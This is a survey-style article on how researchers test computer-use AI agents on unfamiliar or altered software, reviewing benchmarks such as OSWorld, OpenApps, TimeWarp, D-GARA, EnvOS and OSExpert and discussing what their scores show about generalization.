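# Testing AI models on unfamiliar tasks with computer-use agents

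## Computer-use agents and the meaning of "out of distribution"

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that operates computer programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Companies developed these agents for office work such as filling in forms and editing documents, but researchers also use them to study models. The agent needs only a picture of the screen and somewhere to click or type, so researchers can test it on almost any program, including one unlike anything in the model's training. They call a task in such an unfamiliar program "out of distribution", and use it to find out whether the model has learned something general or only the particular things its training covered.

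*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gave good reason to doubt that agents generalize. It reviewed 87 agents and 33 datasets from 2018 to 2024 and listed insufficient generalization first among six research gaps. Agents have improved greatly since then, but it is harder to establish how much of the improvement comes from generalization and how much from training on more of what the tests contain.

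### How an agent works through a task

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's guide for developers, explains the process with a small request: save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The harness, meaning the software that feeds the model its observations and carries out its actions, sends the model this request and a list of 17 permitted operations, which include clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and taking a screenshot. Then a loop begins:

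1. The model requests a screenshot, and the harness captures the screen and returns the image.
2. The model outputs a click at a pixel position, 512 across and 742 down, to open the web browser. The harness performs the click, because the model has no direct connection to the machine.
3. With the browser open, the model outputs a click near the top of the screen, the text "pictures of cats", and a request for a new screenshot.
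4. The harness carries these out in order and returns the new image, from which the model works out its next action.

The loop ends when the model replies without requesting any action, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes the same loop for OpenAI's models.

A more formal version helps, because it names the parts that a researcher can vary. Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, a framework for turning ordinary software into test environments, define an environment *E* as one or more programs running in an operating system, with a specified starting state *s*₀. A task adds an instruction *p* in ordinary language and a verifier *V*. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, usually a screenshot, and performs an action *a*ₜ, after which the environment returns *o*ₜ₊₁. This continues for at most *T* steps.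 The full record of observations and actions is the trajectory, and *V* maps the trajectory to a score. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write the agent's side of the exchange as

*a*ₜ ∼ π(· | *q*, *h*ₜ),

where *q* is the task material, *h*ₜ is the history of observations and actions up to that point, and π is the agent, which draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on both.

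Two features of this set-up matter for unfamiliar tasks. First, a screenshot shows only part of the machine's state. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a saved file and an unsaved one, which may differ on the screen by a single character in the title bar. Someone who knows the program knows where to look. Second, the agent has a limited number of steps. Exploring an unfamiliar program uses up steps, so a tight limit penalizes an agent for exploring when it needs to.

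### OSWorld and the rise in scores

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of ordinary computer use, with 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux. The tasks use common programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the GIMP image editor and the Thunderbird mail client. Many come from public tutorials, how-to sites and question-and-answer forums. A typical task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. When the agent stops, a script written for that task checks the resulting files and settings.

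For a human baseline, Xie and colleagues gave the tasks to computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used the programs before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. The best model, GPT-4 working from a written description of the screen's contents, completed 12.24% within a limit of 15 steps. No model that worked from screenshots alone completed more than 5.80%.

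Pillai and colleagues report that leading agents exceeded 85% by July 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on August 1 and the best agent system of any kind at 90.2%.

The earliest and latest scores in this climb come from somewhat different versions of the test. XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, fixed more than 300 issues for the "Verified" edition of July 2025, and Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark, found that about another 10% of the task instructions had changed since. When maintainers repair an impossible task, scores can rise without any model getting better. But students completed 72% of the tasks before the repairs, so impossible tasks can explain only the smaller part of a rise of more than 70 points. Comparisons with people need more care, because an agent "above the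 human baseline" has outscored students who were using the software for the first time and were tested on an older edition of the tasks.

Epoch AI concluded that a near-perfect score would mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks in popular open-source programs on Linux. Its example of a median-length task, filling the background of an image with green, takes six actions. Almost half of the tasks need little or no work in the graphical interface (the windows, buttons and menus people use to operate a program). XLANG Lab wrote in 2025 that the leading models succeeded primarily because of extensive human trajectory data, meaning recordings of people at work on a computer. The progress is real, but if XLANG Lab is right, the scores mostly show that training on computer use produces skill at computer use. They are weak evidence of how well a model would handle a program for which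 no such recordings exist.

Other researchers have similar doubts. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that high scores on the current tests reveal little about an agent's ability to operate the specialized software that much of the economy depends on. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor with far longer tasks, argues that short, narrow tasks overstate progress. The most direct evidence comes from *OS-Omni* (2026), a set of 300 long tasks across desktop, mobile and web environments. All three frontier models in that study beat people on Linux, but the best result was 25.6 percentage points below human performance on macOS and 33.5 points below on iOS. Uneven training is a plausible explanation, since so much published work on these agents uses Linux. Differences in screen size and gestures between phones and desktop computers could also contribute to the gap on iOS.

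### Four kinds of departure

A model's training distribution is the range of tasks and environments its training examples came from. A test is out of distribution when it differs from that range in some way, but the label means little unless the difference is specified. The studies of computer-use agents involve four main kinds of difference.

In the mildest case, only the appearance changes. The agent can operate the program, but its window has moved, or its colors or icons are different. Xie and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 28 tasks at which their agent did relatively well, completing the whole task in about 51% of attempts. They moved the window, shrank it, or cluttered the screen with irrelevant programs, which would inconvenience most people only briefly, if at all. The agent's success rate fell by more than 60% of its original level, and in some cases by as much as 80%.

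New software is a larger step, though how large depends on the software. A second text editor puts the same functions under different menus. Professional programs are harder, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the difficulty comes more from the profession's conventions and the hidden dependencies between parts of the work than from the unfamiliar layout. An action can look sensible on the screen and still alter the wrong object or produce a file that nobody can use at the next stage.

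Other tasks, mostly games without a manual, have unknown rules. The agent has to experiment to learn what each key does and sometimes what counts as winning. Knowing where menus are in most programs is of little use.

The last kind is a new domain, in which the agent uses the screen for something other than office work. For instance, Aggarwal and Welleck wrote a program that displays a three-dimensional building and provides buttons for walking and turning, and then had an ordinary computer-use agent find its way to a described destination. The agent is used to clicking buttons but not to navigating a building. These kinds can overlap. For example, a game with unstated rules is usually new software as well.

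### Unfamiliar to whom?

Whether a task is out of distribution depends on which model's training is meant, and which part of it. *ComputerSD* (2026), a paper on a training method, trained agents on 222 OSWorld tasks and held out the other 139 for testing. The held-out tasks were those that involve the Chrome browser or several programs at once, and the paper labels them "OOD", for out of distribution. The label is correct in a narrow sense, relative to the 222 training tasks. But the training started from an existing model, and it would be surprising if a model trained for computer use had never encountered a web browser.

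With commercial models, outsiders cannot even draw the line that *ComputerSD* drew, because the companies keep their training data secret. The available evidence suggests that this data covers computer use broadly. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, reports that computer use is increasingly a priority in new releases, and Epoch AI suspects that the major developers train on data from every available operating system. Researchers can show that a task is probably new to such a model, for example by basing it on a program written after the model's release, but they would need the company's records to prove it.

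*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which predates these agents, informally describes generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from those previously encountered. It distinguishes two kinds. System-centric generalization concerns situations that the system itself has not encountered. Developer-aware generalization is stricter because the situation must be new to both the system and the people who built it. Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles in advance and written the solution into the code, so in Chollet's view the developer passes the test, not the program.

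By this stricter standard, OSWorld is weak evidence even if no developer trained on any of its tasks. The tasks are public, and XLANG Lab thanks OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, all of which develop models, among the institutions that gave feedback and took part in the repairs. Their involvement was proper and presumably improved the benchmark, but it means that people at those companies knew the test closely and could choose training data with such tasks in mind. Adding more tasks of the same sort would not help. Chollet argues that a longer list still measures particular skills if developers know it in advance, and he calls for test tasks unknown to both the system and its developers.

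Chollet also grades generalization by its reach. Local generalization, or robustness, covers new examples of a known task, including disturbances that the developers anticipated. Broad generalization, or flexibility, covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the developers could not have foreseen. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A moved window tests local generalization. New software and unknown rules test broad generalization if they are really new, and a new domain may test more than that. These matches are approximate because they depend on the model's training. For a model trained on thousands of simulated buildings, walking through another one tests only local generalization.

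### What the method offers and where it is weak

Computer-use agents are attractive for this purpose mainly because so much of the setup can stay fixed. Aggarwal and Welleck used one harness, one system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) and one set of mouse and keyboard actions for tasks as different as walking through a building and marking moving objects in a video. Only the program on the screen changed. The usual alternative is to build a special connection between the model and each task, and whoever builds it tends to put some knowledge of the task into it. Screen images are also more uniform than the underlying code of web pages and programs, which is why Sager and colleagues recommend working from images.

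People can also be given the same screen and the same instruction, as the OSWorld students were, so a model's score of 40% can be compared with a human score. The comparison is imperfect because an adult's years of experience with icons and menus may differ from what the model's training contained.

The main difficulty is that unfamiliarity is only one of many possible causes of a failed attempt. The agent may have misread the screen, missed the button, lost track of an earlier step or reasoned badly. In 2024, Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, frequently after the agent had written down a sound plan. A low score on a new program at the time would have reflected inaccurate clicking more than an inability to adapt. Other failures were more relevant to adaptation. Asked to reduce the brightness of an image in GIMP, one agent did not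 find the right menu and tried things at random until it ran out of steps.

Clicking errors now seem to be a smaller part of the problem. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 15.3% of them the verdict was wrong, because the agent had succeeded or the task was broken. They sorted the 122 genuine failures by the earliest decisive mistake. Execution errors, which include misplaced clicks, accounted for 13.9%, planning errors for 35.2%, and failures to check results or respond to feedback for 39.3%. The most common single fault was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times without the screen changing. These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2024, because Xie and colleagues counted every failure in which a misclick occurred. The diagnoses are also rough, since the two AI models that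 first labeled the failures agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

A low score on an unfamiliar task is hard to interpret alone, because an agent that clicks a button that does nothing 27 times in an unfamiliar program might well do the same in a familiar one. A high score is ambiguous too, since Pillai and colleagues note that an agent can reach the goal despite having misread the screen. Researchers therefore need to test the same agent, with the same harness and step limit, on a familiar task that differs only in the respect under study. The gap between the two scores is better evidence about novelty than either score by itself. The easiest way to create such a pair of tasks is to alter a program that the agent already operates well.

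## Experiments that change the look or behaviour of a known program

Researchers have altered the fonts, colors and whole design of websites, interrupted agents with pop-ups, and changed the facts halfway through a task. A lower score on an altered program may be due to chance, because an agent can succeed on one attempt at an unchanged task and fail on the next.

### OpenApps

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025), a project from Meta's AI research laboratory, provides six simple programs: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, an online shop and a code editor. Text files set the colors, fonts, labels and contents, so a researcher can produce thousands of versions by editing a few lines. The programs run on a single ordinary processor, so repeated attempts take little computing power.

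The team chose fifteen short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list or deleting an event from the calendar. Seven agents attempted them in eight versions of the programs, for a total of more than 10,000 runs. One version was the default. Three changed the appearance, using a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a hard-to-read script font. The other four changed the content. One of these was in German, and the rest contained long, misleading or adversarial descriptions, such as a banner with a message that the task was already complete.

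To judge success, a script compares the complete state of the programs with the state that the task calls for:

*r* = 1 if *s*ₜ = *s*_target, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that adds the milk but also deletes a calendar event therefore fails. This check is stricter than looking only for the requested change, and it makes it hard to dispute what happened in a run.

The small models were very sensitive to the version. Kimi-VL, an open model, averaged 63% in its best version and 4% in its worst, excluding tasks it never completed in any version. Over all fifteen tasks, it completed 21% in the default version, 29% in black and white, and 2% in German. The fall from 21% to 2% is severe, but Kimi-VL failed most of the tasks even in the default version. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which its developers trained specifically to operate screens, fell from 41% in the default version to 5% with the dark theme.

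For the larger models, Ullrich and colleagues emphasize one task, sending a message. They report that success varied from 75% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 42% to 0% for GPT-4o, depending on the version of the program. In their detailed results, the task is to forward one contact's latest message to another, and Claude's highest success rate is 100%, not 75%. Some of the percentages may rest on fewer than ten attempts, because they look like fractions of small numbers (42.86% is three sevenths and 22.22% is two ninths). GPT-4o did best with the hard-to-read font and succeeded only 7% of the time in the default version, which would be surprising if unfamiliar styling were the problem.

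These two models' average scores over all the tasks changed little between versions. Claude's ranged from 69% to 82%, and GPT-4o's from 78% to 84%. GPT-4o's average was lowest in the default version, so none of the seven alterations reduced it. All the models in the study are now old, but even in 2025 it was mostly the small ones that lost a lot.

The agents' behavior changed along with their scores. Ullrich and colleagues counted loops, in which an agent repeats the same action or sequence of actions, and found an average of 0.20 per successful run and 1.5 per failed run. UI-TARS looped nearly twice as often with the dark theme as in the default version. But a stuck agent tends to repeat itself, so the loops may be a symptom of failure more than a cause.

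The number of invalid actions, meaning commands that the harness does not offer or cannot interpret, also varied. GPT-4o produced none in the default version and 0.07 per run with adversarial descriptions. UI-TARS produced 0.71 per run with the dark theme and 2.60 with adversarial descriptions. Ullrich and colleagues call these hallucinated actions, but some of UI-TARS's most common ones were commands to wait or to finish, which are sensible actions. Some of the invalid actions probably occurred because the commands the model learned in training differ from those the harness accepts.

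Changes in behavior did not always come with similar changes in success rate. Qwen2.5-VL opened a program irrelevant to the task in 3% of default runs and 45% of runs with adversarial descriptions, but its average success rate was 8% in default runs and 10% with adversarial descriptions.

### Separating chance from the change

Ullrich and colleagues use two standard deviations to compare ordinary luck with the effect of the version. The first is calculated from an agent's results over repeated attempts in a single version, and the second from the pooled attempts in all the versions. The relation between them is easiest to see with variances, the squares of standard deviations.

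Suppose that an agent completes a task in 60% of attempts with a light theme and 20% with a dark one, and makes equally many attempts with each. Its mean success rate is 40%. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a success rate of *p* gives a variance of *p*(1 − *p*):

- The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 with the light theme and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with the dark one, for an average of 0.20 within versions.
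- The two success rates each lie 0.2 from the mean of 0.4, so the variance between versions is 0.2² = 0.04.
- The total is 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24, which is also what a pooled success rate of 40% gives directly, since 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

In general, with *R* for the result of an attempt and *p*ᵥ for the success rate in version *v*,

Var(*R*) = E[*p*ᵥ(1 − *p*ᵥ)] + Var(*p*ᵥ).

Running an unchanged task many times estimates only the part within versions.

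The pooled measure also responds little to a large loss. In the example, the agent has lost two thirds of its success rate, but the standard deviation rises only from 0.45 within versions to 0.49 overall. For Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the overall deviation was in many cases more than twice the deviation within a version. Doubling a standard deviation quadruples the variance, so in those cases more than three quarters of the variance must have come from differences between versions. That is possible only if an agent nearly always completes a task in some versions and nearly never in others. When asked to remove a saved place from the map, for example, UI-TARS succeeded in 93% of attempts in the default version and 100% in black and white, but in none with the dark theme.

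A model can have a small spread because it fails in every version. In a follow-up test with popular fonts, color palettes and languages, GPT-4o had to add items to the to-do list using only screenshots. It failed in all ten versions, so its spread was zero.

### Websites from different years

When real programs change, they usually change in several ways at once. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, drawing on archived pages from different eras of the web. It kept the 231 goals and the underlying data the same in every version, which gives 1,386 tasks. The versions differ both in how they look and in how a visitor has to use them. Some old pages have the search box at the bottom and no table of contents, while a modern version of the shop interrupts the visitor with pop-up advertisements. The human baseline was 97.1% in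 every version.

Ishmam and Marino tested only small open models, which did badly throughout. How much their success rates varied across versions depended on what the harness showed them. When Qwen-3 VL 8B received the code of each page as text, its success rate ranged from 20.4% to 27.8%. With screenshots in which each clickable element was numbered, it ranged from 2.6% to 21.4%. Ishmam and Marino attribute the wider range to the visual design of the web, which they say has changed more than the code beneath it. With plain screenshots, the model never exceeded 1.3%. Its success rate had so little room to fall that a small difference between versions would be weak evidence of robustness.

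Their training experiments are more informative about generalization because the researchers knew which versions the model had practiced on. They trained Qwen-3 4B on the oldest version alone and tested it on new goals. Its success rates from the oldest version to the fifth were 23.0%, 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7%. Before this training, it had scored 22.0% on the oldest version and 18.8% on the fifth. Training therefore raised its success rate by one percentage point on the oldest version and cut it by about half on the modern fifth version.

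Such training can still teach more than the details of one design. Llama-3.1 8B completed at most 1% of tasks before training, but between 7% and 18% in every version after practicing on the oldest. It had presumably learned the basics of operating a web page, which Qwen already knew. Training on several versions also helped. After practicing on the first five, Qwen completed 29.7% of tasks in the held-out sixth, up from 23.0% before training. However, the sixth version was a redesign of websites on which the model had practiced, which makes it an easier test than held-out software.

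Ishmam and Marino can attribute these differences to the redesigns but not to any particular element of them, because a page from another era differs in layout, search function and code all at once.

### Interruptions

Other researchers leave the program unchanged and disturb the agent's work. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine everyday disturbances to each of the 369 OSWorld tasks, making 3,321 tasks in total. Some disturbances change what the agent sees, such as pop-ups, subtitles or a different screen resolution. Others change what happens during the task, such as an accidental click or a minimized window. The rest start the machine in a faulty state, with no network connection or with a login screen for which the agent has no password.

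In the case studies, UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked on pop-ups that did not cover the button it needed, mistook the effects of an accidental click for the result of its own last action, and kept trying to use the web without a connection. The last behaviour is weaker evidence about adaptation because an agent may be unable to finish a web task offline, though the model could still have stopped and reported the problem.

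*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 152 tasks in popular Android apps, each run with and without interruptions such as battery warnings, permission requests and crashes. With the interruptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 80.3% to 68.4%, and GPT-4o from 69.1% to 60.5%. AgentCPM-GUI, a small model trained for phone screens, fell from 59.9% to 27.0%.

They also report a "robust success rate", the share of tasks completed without interruption that the agent also completed with one. GPT-4o's rate was 66.7%, but the underlying counts suggest that this overstates the effect of interruptions. GPT-4o completed 105 tasks without interruptions and 92 with them, but only 70 were the same tasks. It lost 35 and gained 22 that it had failed without interruptions. An interruption such as a battery warning is unlikely to help an agent complete a task, so the 22 gains are probably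 ordinary variation between attempts, and many of the 35 losses must be too. The net loss of 13 tasks is a better guide to the effect. AgentCPM-GUI lost 55 tasks and gained 5, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Even these losses may understate the difficulty, because an agent that copes with pop-ups may only have learned to dismiss them. Most of the interruptions were easy to dismiss, and agents usually pressed "Close" and carried on. Chen and colleagues therefore removed that option in a further test, so that the agent had to accept an update, for example, and then find its way back to the task. Qwen2.5-VL's robust success rate was 96.2% when it could dismiss the message and 41.3% when it could not, while AgentCPM-GUI's rates were 82.4% and 9.3%.

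### Facts that change during a task

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed the correct answer while the agent was working, which a dark theme does not do. They describe each change as ρ = (δ, τ, *c*, *g*), where δ alters a record, τ is the event that triggers the alteration, *c* determines what the agent is shown afterwards, and *g* ensures that the alteration happens only once.

One of their two tasks is the approval of insurance claims, in which the correct amount is

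approved amount = min(claim − deductible, current limit).

In one instance the claim is 4,006.22 and the deductible 75, which leaves 3,931.22. The run then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent opens the policy page, which gives a limit of 1,400.
2. When the agent next makes a relevant request, the database raises the limit to 3,575 without any announcement.
3. Before approving the claim, the agent sees either nothing further or the current policy record, depending on the condition.
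4. A script checks the approved amount. The correct answer is 3,575, and an agent relying on the old limit will approve 1,400.

The other task is to book a clinic appointment after the location of a session has changed. This task has a third condition, in which the agent sees a reminder to check the session and a link to its record, but not the new location. Kadu and colleagues ran the same instances under every condition, and the agent could look at the original record again at any time.

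| Task and model | Nothing further | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claims, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | no such condition | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claims, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | no such condition | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | no such condition | 5 of 10 |

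The statistical test uses only the instances in which two conditions gave different results. In clinic booking, 13 instances favored showing the current value over the reminder, and none favored the reminder. If either direction were equally likely, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002. Correcting for the study's twelve tests raises it to 0.003. Sonnet's split of eight to none gives 0.008 before correction and 0.08 after. Gemini's split of five to none gives 0.06 before correction. Ten instances were too few to settle whether the display helped Gemini, although the rise from none to five suggests that it may have.

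Without help, Opus 5 succeeded every time at the insurance task and never at the clinic task, and the wording of the instructions may explain much of this difference. The insurance instruction called for the limit "as it stands when you approve", and Opus looked up the policy again in all ten runs without the display. The clinic instruction had no comparable phrase, and Opus followed the link in only one of 16 runs even with the reminder. Sonnet had the same insurance instruction but checked the policy again in only one of ten runs, so the model matters as well.

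Without the display, Gemini approved an outdated amount in nine of ten runs. With the display, it failed five times, each time because it reached the limit of 40 actions before approving anything. A higher limit might have produced a different score.

The record changed in every matched run, so the comparison measures how much it helps to show the new value, but not how much harm the change did. The control runs, in which the relevant fact stayed the same, all succeeded. This suggests that the agents could do the basic tasks, but there were only three or four such runs for each model and task.

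Kadu and colleagues gave the agents the text of each page and a numbered list of its elements along with a screenshot, and the agents selected elements by number. This rules out misplaced clicks as an explanation for failure, but the results don't show how an agent working only from screenshots would have done. The team had planned a screenshot-only version of the insurance task but stopped before running any model, because 18 of 144 page checks did not fit on the screen and 4 of 404 values were illegible.

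An agent's stored instructions can go out of date, just as stored facts can. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model, qwen3:8b, a shopping procedure of finding the cheapest suitable item in each category and adding up the prices. This procedure was wrong in one task, where the two cheapest items cost $8 together but a higher-priced pair cost $7 after a $5 discount. The model chose the discounted pair whether or not it had the procedure. The errors Cao had predicted did not occur in any of the 32 runs, eight of which had no stored procedure.

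This evidence is narrow because Cao ran each condition once, on short texts that contained every price and rule the model needed, with no program to operate. Cao usefully distinguishes between a procedure that does not fit, an error, and an error that the procedure caused. In an earlier pilot, the model reached a total of $36.80 with the procedure and $20.00 without it. This looked like interference from memory, but follow-up tests found no recurring pattern.

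Opus and Sonnet also did well once they saw the new value, but an example from Chen and colleagues suggests that outdated memories can do harm even when the current facts are in view. GPT-4o had typed a search term into a shopping app when the app crashed. It restarted the app correctly and returned to the search page, but then pressed the search button even though the box now contained a suggested term instead of its own. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agent giving more weight to its record of earlier actions than to what was on the screen.

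### What an altered program can test

These experiments can trace a drop in performance to a known change, but the drop may depend on a combination of conditions. In a separate OpenApps test on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, UI-TARS completed 69% of tasks in the default version and 6% with the dark theme. At 1280 by 720, the figures were 63% and 61%. The dark theme alone therefore does not explain the drop at the higher resolution.

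A failure that looks visual can also come from a page's underlying code. Most real redesigns change both the appearance and the code, so a researcher who does the same cannot tell which change caused the failure. *Affora* (2026), a study of how to design interfaces for agents, addresses this by varying the styling and layout while keeping the underlying structure that identifies the buttons and their states fixed.

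Tests on altered programs show much less about whether an agent can learn something new. The delete button in a dark calendar still deletes events, so an agent can succeed there by ignoring the change. In Chollet's terms, this is local generalization. EnvOS requires more, because the agent must replace one fact with another, but it does not have to work out how an insurance portal functions. An agent that checks its information and knows ordinary software well could pass even the hardest of these tests without being able to learn an unfamiliar program.

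### Newer models and longer tasks

The exact percentages from OpenApps and TimeWarp should not be applied to the leading models of late 2026. The largest losses came from small models that could barely do the tasks in the first place, and the stronger models of 2025 were already fairly stable on average. A dark theme or a German menu is unlikely to make a leading agent fail a task of a few steps.

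GPT-4o achieved its high scores with a text description of the screen, which may largely explain its resistance to changes in appearance. In a follow-up test on 12 simple tasks, it completed all of them with that description but at most 11% from screenshots alone. Agents that work from pixels can also withstand visual changes, however. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark of disturbed interfaces, reports that visual noise reduced the performance of Anthropic's 2024 computer-use agent by only 6.6%, and that of two other agents that click by screen position by 10.1% and 12.5%.

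A more serious limitation is that the tasks are short. If an unfamiliar design added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at every step, an agent would still finish a five-step task 95% of the time, and the difference would barely show in a test like OpenApps. Pillai and colleagues put the average OSWorld 2.0 task at about 318 actions, and the same agent would finish a task of that length only 4% of the time. Real agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes, so the true loss would be smaller, but good results on short tasks do not rule out a substantial effect on long ones.

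The tests also do not cover the kind of variation that most users create. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), a study of phone agents, points out that robustness research has concentrated on artificial or temporary changes. A person's own messages, files and settings change a program permanently, in ways no one designed as a test.

The difficulty with changing facts seems more likely to persist, because Kadu and colleagues found it in much newer models. Pillai and colleagues provide some independent support. They gave eight families of leading models three screenshots from a recorded task, sometimes with an unrelated screenshot mixed in, and asked them to put the screenshots in order. When all three belonged to the task, the best model did so correctly 65.1% of the time, which is well above guessing but far from reliable. An agent that cannot put two screens in order will have trouble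 identifying which of two conflicting values is current.

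## Tests on software that agents have rarely or never used

An agent may not be able to rely on what it knows of ordinary software when it uses a program for designing circuits or analyzing flights. Agents score far lower in such programs than on the OSWorld benchmark. But researchers who choose unusual software have mostly chosen difficult tasks too, so a low score may reflect the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's unfamiliarity with the software.

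### GauntletBench

In *Running the Gauntlet*, Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents in five professional web applications that earlier benchmarks had mostly left out: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeler, a flight analyzer and a circuit designer. Their benchmark, GauntletBench, has 20 tasks for each application. The tasks focus on three visual abilities: following events over time, understanding graphics such as diagrams, and reasoning about three-dimensional space. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without expertise completed over 80%. *cua-speedrun* notes that several developers were reporting above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified around the same time.

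The human result shows that the tasks are feasible and do not require professional training, but not that unfamiliarity stopped the agents. Most adults can judge whether one object is behind another in any program, and a model that is bad at this would fail even in a 3D modeler it had practiced on for months. Vysotskyi and colleagues attribute the low score both to the neglected abilities and to weak generalization, but a single success rate cannot show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers could show the model only a screenshot from the task and ask which object is in front. A model that answers correctly but still fails the task has some problem other than perception.

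The 19.1% figure also dates from June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it may not reflect the current gap. Scores on hard computer-use tests also depend heavily on how much computation an agent may use. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 completed 33.0% of the tasks at medium effort and 44.3% at maximum effort.

*Workflow-GYM*, a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed laboratory and two partners, has 300 tasks in more than 50 specialized tools. The strongest models completed around 30% of them. The tasks are long, so the low scores may reflect their length rather than the unfamiliar software, just as low scores on GauntletBench may reflect its visual difficulty.

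### Exploring a program before the test

In *OSExpert*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same agents in both unfamiliar and familiar programs, which makes the results easier to interpret. Of the 113 tasks in their benchmark, OSExpert-Eval, 50 use software that they consider unseen. Twenty of these are in Tableau, a data visualization program, and 30 are in MiniWord, a text editor that the team wrote with an unusual layout and vivid icons. The other 63 use GIMP and LibreOffice, both part of OSWorld. Of those 63, 30 are long and 33 require precise actions such as tracing the outline of an object.

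MiniWord's interface was certainly new to the models. Tableau is a weaker example of unfamiliar software because it is a popular product with many public tutorials, though Liu and colleagues say it rarely appears in the training of computer-use agents.

They tested five agents: OpenCUA-7B, OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, Qwen-3-VL-8B, and the more elaborate systems CoAct-1 and Agent-S3, the latter running GPT-5. Each could take up to 30 steps per task. A practiced person needs fewer than ten for most of the tasks and 14 for the longest. The team puts the agents' success rate on unseen interfaces and precise actions at 0% to 10%. In the two unseen programs alone, it was 0% to 6%.

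They also built an agent that explores a program before the test. The procedure is a depth-first search, which follows one path through the menus to its end before trying another:

1. The agent lists the menus and buttons on the opening screen and puts a selection of them on a stack of things to try.
2. It takes the most recent item from the stack, restarts the program, and replays the stored actions that lead to that point.
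3. It performs the next action, and a feedback module, which is also an AI model, judges the new screen.
4. If the action opened something further, such as a dialog box, the follow-up plans go onto the stack. If it completed a function, the agent saves the steps as a skill. If it failed, the agent retries a limited number of times and then records the function as one that it cannot perform.

The agent then combines the saved skills into longer procedures. During the test, a small model trained on these skills writes a complete plan for each task, and the agent gives up early on functions it has recorded as failures.

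| Tasks | Best of the five agents | Qwen-3-VL-8B alone | Qwen-3-VL-8B after exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tableau (unseen) | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| MiniWord (unseen) | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| GIMP, long | 6% | 0% | 33% |
| LibreOffice, long | 8% | 0% | 29% |
| GIMP, precise actions | 7% | 7% | 28% |
| LibreOffice, precise actions | 10% | 10% | 26% |

The rise from 0% to 37% in MiniWord is good evidence that a small model can learn to use a new program if it has the chance to practice. GPT-5's knowledge does not explain the rise, because the result was the same when Qwen-3-VL-8B did all the exploring. A full exploration of MiniWord visited 415 states, and exploring a program with GPT-5 cost about $20 to $50. The harness also contributed, since Liu and colleagues designed the search and supplied a library of ready-made precise actions. With exploration but without that library, the agent still completed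 30% of tasks in MiniWord.

The table is much weaker evidence that agents do badly *because* a program is new. All five did just as badly in GIMP and LibreOffice, and exploring helped about as much there. The same small model completed between 27% and 45% of ordinary OSWorld tasks in these two programs, and exploring added about four percentage points at most. Making the tasks longer was therefore enough to reduce its success rate to zero in software it could already operate. Scores in familiar programs were so low that novelty could hardly reduce them further.

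The five agents are also old by now, and a limit of 30 steps gave them little opportunity to explore during the test itself.

### Two hundred programs chosen by economic weight

Aggarwal and colleagues used Gym-Anything to build CUA-World, a collection of 12,103 tasks in 200 programs. They chose programs mainly by their estimated contribution to the US economy:

GDP of a program = Σ (GDP of occupation × share of work done on computers × category's share of that work × program's share of the category),

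where the sum runs over about 900 occupations. To take invented numbers, suppose that an occupation produces $100 billion, does half its work on computers, spends 20% of that in spreadsheets, and does 60% of its spreadsheet work in Excel. It adds $6 billion to Excel's total. An AI model estimated the last two shares, so the results are approximate.

This produced a catalog of about 16,600 programs, of which about 3,400 could run on an isolated test machine without a paid license or special hardware. The team often substituted a free program for a commercial one, and chose the final 200 to represent all 22 major occupation groups. Economically important programs are not necessarily rare, and the collection includes familiar ones such as Firefox and GIMP as well as tools for digital forensics and epidemiology.

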